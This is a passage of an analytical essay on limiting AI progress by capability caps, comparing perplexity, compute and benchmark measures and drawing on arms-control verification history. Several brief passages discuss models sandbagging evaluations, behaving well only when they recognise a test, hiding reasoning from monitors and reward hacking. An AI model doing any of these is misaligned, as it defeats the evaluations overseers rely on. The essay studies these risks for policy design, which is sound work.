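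METR was cautious about the result. The factor could be from about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index has a matching break. When Kaplan released Anthropic's curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seemed to be falling faster in 2026, though the change was less clear.

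Three METR researchers suggest that the measures disagree because models differ in how well they use long outputs, and capability tests usually let them write at length. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved on the tests for years while the underlying prediction score barely moved. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

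The sudden drop might also reflect a backlog of research that OpenAI applied all at once. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described the company's model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and then used compute it had been unable to exploit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

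The backlog explanation seems at least as good as feedback from AI research, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which is right. A backlog would produce one burst, after which growth would slow again, while feedback would keep the new rate going or raise it further. Estimating p from the curve would require knowing how fast OpenAI's models would have improved if its staff and chips had stayed the same, but both changed.

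### How far apart developers are

The best public evidence on present gaps compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the capability index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap has been fairly steady.

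The lag was longer in the early years. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, no open model closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo was released. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched it that December, with a combined score of 94.1 against 95.5.

The lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. It could grow for commercial reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests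 that closed developers may gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, since makers of downloadable models don't see most of that kind of feedback.

If each index point makes AI research 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, an 8-point lead would make it about twice as productive. The laggard can often remove much of that advantage by paying to use the leader's public model. But rivals cannot rent a model that the leader keeps to itself, or train on its answers, so the longer the leader holds it back, the lower c becomes. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, and Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their research systems internally first.

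## Measuring capability on a common scale

To find out whether parity holds, or whether anyone has passed a cap, evaluators have to score agents that different companies built in different ways, and score them correctly even when an agent or its developer would prefer a false result. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for a shared scale. It asked AI companies to compare their models by perplexity and to agree on limits tied to it. Within two weeks, critics had examined the idea in detail and Anthropic had responded with its own figures.

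### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for all T tokens of a text gives the log-perplexity, L:

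L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

perplexity = e^L

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Then L is about 0.77 and the perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have an L of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

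L equals the pretraining loss, and it also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token at even odds takes one bit and a less likely one takes more. A model that predicts a text better can therefore store it in less space. Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from training a good compressor, and that the many other techniques in AI mainly harness it.

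Loss also has practical advantages. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, lists several of Pachocki's reasons for using it. One number covers a wide range of abilities, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do. It might give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks.

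*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's most recent models score below 0.8. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scores 0.732. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet some concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Neither his essay nor Altman and Brockman's later one gives a number for the first limit. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

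The window is an extrapolation from recent progress, and nobody has a theory that links particular scores to particular abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that not one person on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki himself notes that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss has a floor. If the floor for OpenAI's test text were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about 13% of the avoidable loss, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it. Equal steps in loss may therefore be very unequal steps in ability, which complicates setting a tolerance.

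### Why two companies' scores do not match up

Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Perplexity | 2.46 | 2.12 |
| Total loss | 225 | 225 |
| Loss per byte | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Models A and B could each compress the text from 8,000 bits to about 325. B looks better only because it spreads the same total loss over more tokens, which lowers its loss per token. A cap that forbade any loss below 0.80 per token would stop B but not A.

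An evaluator can easily make the correction by multiplying the loss per token by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of bytes, which is the same for everyone. The correction matters in practice because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for this wasn't hard. Davidmanheim agreed that it could be done, but thought a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why fairness requires the adjustment. OpenAI's own curve may have the same problem, since the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

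Correcting for bytes only helps if everyone uses the same text, because routine computer code is far easier to predict than poetry. OpenAI had a good reason to test its models on private code, since a model can score well on text it memorized during training, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its best internal model of November 2026. These losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. If they could, Claude 1 would be a far better predictor than anything OpenAI has built since, which nobody believes.

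A neutral body could fix this with a shared test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that would be fairly easy. The body would have to keep finding new text, since leaked text could no longer be used, and would need access to unreleased models before post-training. Both seem manageable if companies give evaluators access.

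*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, even on a shared text, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right with 99% confidence but gives the true answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.0001, so its average loss is 0.93. The other gets only seven right, with 60% confidence in every answer, and its average loss is 0.63. Over billions of tokens, the effect of such errors should partly average out, but a small difference in loss between two developers' models is weak evidence about which is more capable.

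### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

He objected first that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's capability index, and the company's figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them, make the point very clearly:

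| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is 12 points less capable, so a cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Epoch AI, which runs its index independently, also puts o3 well above GPT-4.5, at about 147 against 137, with margins of error that don't overlap. This suggests that Anthropic's choice of tests did not produce these gaps.

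Kaplan's next objection was that companies could make their loss look worse at almost no cost. For example, they could change how the learning rate decays towards the end of pretraining, train the model on an objective slightly different from next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from what the model was trained on. None of this need weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

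Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to text that does occur, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Any competent auditor would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, they suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps give the model extra training to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They worry more that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have honest reasons to make its model predict several tokens at once, which might also raise the model's loss.

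Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to him, expects that it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming useful abilities. AI companies normally compete for the highest score, so evaluators have long experience with inflated results and much less with deflated ones. Under a shared limit, however, a developer, or a model acting on its own, might gain from sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability during a test).

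Kaplan's last objection was that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe, because companies would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores at the expense of what its developers wanted. As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, Kaplan compared four models post-trained at about the same time. From the smallest base model to the largest, their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

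The evidence is thin because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was in a test, so it may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well. Neither company has settled the question, but the first two objections would be serious even if reinforcement learning were perfectly safe.

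Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but also have evaluators track an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether a model can evade the company's monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research while people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would apply these measures to unreleased models, since those are most likely to accelerate the research. Lorica has similar priorities and argues that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

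This is a sensible design for an alarm, because any one of the measures could trigger a closer look. It is less useful for parity. If one company leads on the capability index and another on research acceleration, the parties have to agree on how to weigh the two before they can say who is ahead, and more measurement won't settle that. Even a single index can be disputed. Anthropic's version gives Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so the three-point lead may come partly from the settings.

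### How much a cap on loss would slow

If post-training can go on improving a model whose loss stays the same, it is worth knowing how fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published an estimate in November 2026, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The smallest had 8 billion adjustable numbers and the largest a trillion. He measured how well each base model predicted text written after all of them had finished training, corrected for their different tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date:

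index score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The yearly gain between models with the same loss, c, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the period, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier (interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. He adds that this doesn't make a cap a bad idea, since half speed might be the right speed.

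The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores, and the result changes little whether he measures loss on code, web pages or a mixture. This somewhat eases critics' concern that OpenAI's decision to test only on code might make newer models look better than they are, since companies now train them on more code. It also suggests that a shared test text wouldn't have to be perfect.

Ivanov is much less sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. In the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, the company gained about 18 points on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss, a faster rise than that of the whole open-weight frontier in Ivanov's data. A cap on loss would hardly have slowed it. However, reasoning models first appeared during those months, and such a jump may not happen again.

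A limit on loss could also cause trouble when it ends, because companies can keep looking for better pretraining methods as long as they don't use them on a bigger or better model. Larsen and colleagues worry about the resulting "overhang", a stock of discoveries that a company could apply all at once if it broke the agreement, and that a thief could use immediately. If the burst in OpenAI's curve in early 2026 came from a backlog, it gives an idea of how sudden the effect could be. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's base models might already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit, mostly because it would gain time and the parties could amend it later, but they would much prefer one that also restricted the search for better methods.

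### Counting operations

Training compute avoids many of these difficulties. An arithmetic operation is much the same at every company, a developer can't easily make a training run look smaller by teaching the model to perform badly, and no one has to agree on a test. For these or similar reasons, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

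Compute thresholds become less useful as companies get more capability out of each operation. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks a developer that put no limit on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, which would help for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues found for GPT-2, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25 in about two and a half years.

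Compute spent after pretraining creates another gap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that new laws were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length when they run. Progress in pretraining has since sped up again, so the suggestion that it was stalling looks dated, but he was right about the laws. A threshold for one training run does not cover the thousands of experiments before it or the copies run afterwards. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Although it is a good measure of what a company can attempt, it is a poor measure of what any particular model can do.

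### Test scores and task lengths

A benchmark index comes closer to measuring capability, because evaluators score finished models on actual problems. But parity, as defined earlier, limits a ratio, and ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a natural zero, which an index lacks. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places other models relative to those two. GPT-5's score is therefore 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, the ratio would be 1.67 for the same two models.

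The parties could limit the gap in points instead. That limit wouldn't depend on the arbitrary zero, but it would still treat every point as the same size. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the statistical model sets the spacing. The post also notes that people design benchmarks with current models in mind, so two measures can speed up together for reasons that have little to do with capability.

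The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5.2's score at 152, with a margin of error from about 149 to 157. This 8-point range is as wide as the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models. Evaluators could say with some confidence that a developer was 20 points ahead, but could not enforce a tolerance of three points. The scale is therefore better suited to limiting a developer's lead than to enforcing strict parity.

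Task length is a better scale in some ways. METR times how long skilled people take to do various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model can handle tasks twice as long as another can, but that doesn't necessarily make it twice as capable. Long tasks also take a lot of work to calibrate. Timing ten specialists on a single two-week task takes 100 person-days. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

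An alternative is to rate agents the way chess players are rated. The gap between two ratings has a definite meaning because it gives the chance that one player beats the other. On one simple scale, a player one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and a player two units ahead wins 88%. One objection in the forum post is that such ratings mean little outside the contest. That is less of a drawback than usual for parity, because the parties care about whether one agent could defeat the others. Evaluators could have one agent defend a computer network while another attacks it, then swap their roles. The ratings would still hold only for the contests the evaluators had thought of, and an agent might lose on purpose.

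### Effort moves to what the limit misses

Each of these measures is a proxy for capability, so a company under a binding limit has good reason to work on whatever the measure leaves out. A limit on loss makes reinforcement learning more attractive, and a limit on operations per run does the same for better algorithms. If the limit were on an index, companies would invest more in skills it doesn't test or in running more copies for longer. They would be moving their spending to where it still gets results, which needn't involve cheating or even trying to get round the rule. Naval and missile limits similarly moved competition into weapons that the treaties didn't cover.

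A limit that developers can partly work around can still be useful, but how much it achieves depends on how good the substitutes are. As a rough illustration using Ivanov's figures, suppose a cap on loss removes all progress that comes from better pretraining and leaves the other 6.9 points a year. If developers then moved their pretraining staff and chips into post-training and sped up the remaining progress by 50%, they would gain about 10.4 points a year instead of the original 13.3, so the cap would reduce progress by about 22%.

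A broader limit is harder to evade. Stein-Perlman prefers to cap all the compute that companies spend on improving AI, whatever method they use. But it is hard to decide which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a definition that would hold up even if companies relabelled their projects to escape it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would work, but it would also hold back safety research and stop the company from serving its customers. They therefore exempt some work of both kinds, and accept that the rule will sometimes restrict work that doesn't speed up AI. A company could try to hide capabilities work under any of these exemptions.

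## What arms control shows about checking a rival

States have tried to check one another's weapons for about a century. Their record is the best available evidence on the fourth premise, that inspectors can find breaches of a bargain even when the offender hides them. Arms inspectors have had some successes, mostly with things that were large, few and slow to build.

### How soon is soon enough

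The usual test of a treaty comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator of the 1980s. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes his definition, under which verification is effective if one side can detect a militarily significant breach early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", so inspectors don't have to catch everything. Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that no treaty is completely verifiable, and quotes Nitze telling the Senate in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the checks he had helped negotiate.

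What counts as early enough depends on how quickly a cheat pulls ahead. Suppose that parties keeping to a speed limit double their capability every year, while a cheat that started level with them doubles every three months. After a response lag of L years, the cheat's lead is:

lead = 2^(4L) ÷ 2^L = 2^(3L)

| Response lag | Lead if the others double yearly | Lead if the others stand still |
|---|---|---|
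| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 16 |

The last column covers a cap that everyone else has already reached. A stricter limit gives a cheater a bigger lead, so it needs closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman (2019) make a similar point about nuclear weapons in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A limit of a hundred bombs needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when the other side has some too.

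The same formula gives the longest lag the parties can allow. If they agreed on a tolerance of 10%, the limit is about 17 days. If they could restrain an agent three times as capable as each of them, it is a little over six months. A bounded lead is therefore much easier to verify than parity. Slower cheating would be harder to spot but would gain less. A cheat whose capability doubled every nine months would be only 26% ahead after a year.

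Nuclear arsenals allow more time than this, because warheads don't help build more warheads. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, each side could deploy 1,550 warheads. A side that secretly added 500 would have had about 1.3 times as many as the other. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2010) argued that even hundreds of extra warheads would bring no strategic advantage, since the other side could still retaliate. But *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) called the possibility of rapid breakout a key flaw. A breakout in AI could be more dangerous, because capability can feed back into research.

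### Counting ships and silos

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the closest precedent for a parity agreement. It fixed the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The treaty provided for no inspections, and governments relied on spies and newspapers. These were enough to count large ships, which shipyards built in the open over several years. Coe and Vaynman quote a British assessment that "it would not be long before the Admiralty heard" about a new battleship.

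The tonnage of ships was harder to verify than their number. In the 1930s Germany accepted the treaty powers' limit of 35,000 tons per battleship and then built the Bismarck at about 41,700 tons. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, considers the lack of a reliable check on tonnage a fatal flaw, made worse by the other powers' reluctance to enforce the limits. Coe and Vaynman are less critical, because the treaties held down spending on large warships for over a decade and the Admiralty thought it would easily notice a large excess. Both judgements are reasonable, because they apply different standards. An unnoticed excess of 19% did not decide who controlled the sea, but it would violate a parity agreement with a 10% tolerance.

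Competition also moved to smaller ships. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build cruisers of that size. Britain, Japan and the United States closed that gap in 1930. Japanese naval officers had long resented their lower ratio and wanted equality, and in December 1934 Japan openly gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. From the end of 1936 it could legally build whatever it liked. Better verification would not have changed this, because Japan objected to the ratio itself.

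As part of the SALT I agreements, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. A similar American proposal had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

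The counting worked well, but the agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries were learning to put several on each missile. According to Thielmann, each SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile of the period, carried ten warheads, so 308 missiles carried 3,080. A satellite could count the silos but not the warheads inside them. A limit on trained AI models would have a similar gap if developers could run unlimited copies of each.

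Satellites could also catch a serious breach if it involved something large enough to see. Another of the 1972 agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted where each side could put its large radars. In 1983 American analysts spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. That was a long delay, but the radar was still unfinished.

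### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Many of these were on trucks that could move at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections of its own factories.

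The final version was narrower. Each side could keep a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States had devised a sensor for the Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The two governments also exchanged detailed data and eventually carried out 851 inspections.

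Even so, the United States missed one group of banned missiles. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of its SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) reports that the United States learned only then that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them. None of the three had signed the treaty, so it was unclear whether anyone had broken it. AI developers could use the same gap by moving work to countries outside an agreement.

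The INF inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were eliminated. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this left the treaty vulnerable. From 2013 the United States complained to Russia about a new cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes repeated Russian denials, a fruitless meeting of the treaty's commission in 2016 and Russia's deployment of several battalions equipped with the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

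American intelligence had detected the missile, but Russia kept it, so verification had failed by Nitze's standard. More than five years passed between the first complaints and the American withdrawal. In the speed-limit example, a two-year lag would put the cheater 64 times ahead.

New START, which came into force in 2011, had the most developed system of checks. The two governments shared a database that listed every missile and the number of warheads on it. They gave each missile its own identifier and notified each other when missiles moved. Each could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead separately to hide its design, but the inspectors could still count them.

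Ten inspections a year are too few to count all the warheads, but they deter cheating because the hosts do not know which missile the inspectors will choose. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9^10), and twenty would have an 88% chance. Evaluators could check AI developers' training runs or agents the same way, as long as they had a complete list to choose from.

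These checks probably worked as intended. Gottemoeller (2010), who led the American negotiators, testified that Russia had complied with the central limits of the earlier START treaty throughout its life. Ifft, another former negotiator, reports that both countries could count deployed missiles, launchers, warheads and bombers with high confidence. New START's problems were political. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended participation in 2023. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, notes that the United States kept observing the numerical limits anyway.

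In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found no sign of an official answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue.

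On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China to join any new treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks but* (2026) puts China's arsenal at just over 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each, so China has little reason to accept a limit near its present level. Trump says China responds by asking whether he would give up 2,000 of his warheads.

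Inspections depend on the inspected country's continuing consent, so Russia could end them by refusing. The United States still had satellites that could count silos. If an AI developer sent its inspectors away, the inspectors would have much less evidence from other sources.

### Secret programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no way to check compliance. Chayes (2021) explains that remote sensing could not show what was inside a laboratory, and that East and West could not agree on inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines.

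The Soviet biological weapons programme continued for about two decades after such weapons were banned, and its exposure depended on an accident and a defector. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted the violation in 1992.

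Iraq deceived inspectors who had access to the country. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Yet before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came close to building a bomb using undeclared equipment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces the failure to the design of the inspection system, which was mainly meant to confirm that declared material stayed where it should. The system repeatedly missed undeclared sites in several countries.

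Governments then strengthened the system with the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997. Countries that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit suspicious sites far more easily. National intelligence agencies also give inspectors tips about where to look. Baker finds no known major failure where these rules apply. However, countries choose whether to accept them, and Iran stopped applying them in 2021.

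A parity agreement that checked only declared models and data centres would repeat the original mistake of overlooking undeclared ones. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because enriching uranium takes special equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, while a secret AI project can use ordinary commercial chips.

### Why states refuse to be inspected

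States rarely agree to inspections, which is puzzling if inspections can work. Coe and Vaynman think the main reason is that an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the country that allows it. They call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, one side can arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first side will not cheat secretly if:

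[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a round that fails. G is how much more the cheat gets from being armed than from being caught, and k is the cost of trying. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict, and therefore the most the watching side can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss of that reward, and the right side is the expected net gain from a round of cheating.

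Monitoring has to be closer when a cheat can succeed faster. For example, suppose S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The watching side must detect at least 17% of failed rounds if λ is 0.1, and at least 44% if λ is 0.2.

The model assumes that everyone learns of a success immediately, because a newly armed state wants others to know how strong it is. An AI developer with a secret lead might prefer to hide it and extend it. If success stayed secret, the required detection rate in the first case would rise from 17% to 28%, even before counting the benefit of continuing undetected.

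Too much transparency can also prevent a deal, because the more the inspectors see, the more their own government could gain by using the information to attack or rearm. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

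Iraq in the 1990s had no such level. It had given up its banned weapons and suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To confirm that it had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that had hidden the weapons. The same service guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspections. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

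Britain had a more ordinary reason for refusing inspections between the world wars. Its stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", partly because France might then stop trusting British promises of protection. Because a state may refuse an inspection to hide weakness, refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

The trade-off could be especially severe for AI. Examining a missile only shows an inspector how it works, but copying a model's weights gives the inspector the model itself. An inspector who sees how a company trains its models may also save a rival months of research. Inspections could also expose customers' private data and, at some companies, military work. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a party is complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good grounds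 for distrusting the United Nations teams.

### What AI has in common with checkable weapons

A weapon needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, if a state can make it quickly or in many places, or if it resembles something civilian. Coe and Vaynman give the example of warships, which should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance. The two technologies of the 1970s treaties differed in the same way:

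| | Battleships | Missile silos | Biological weapons | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Yes | No | Data centres are, but models are not |
| Few | Yes | Hundreds or more | Possibly many sites | Few leading developers, but unlimited copies |
| Slow to build | Years | Months to years | Weeks, once a factory exists | Months for a new model, less for an upgrade |
| Visible from outside | Yes | Yes | No | Only the buildings and their power supply |
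| Easy to tell from civilian work | Yes | Yes | No | No |

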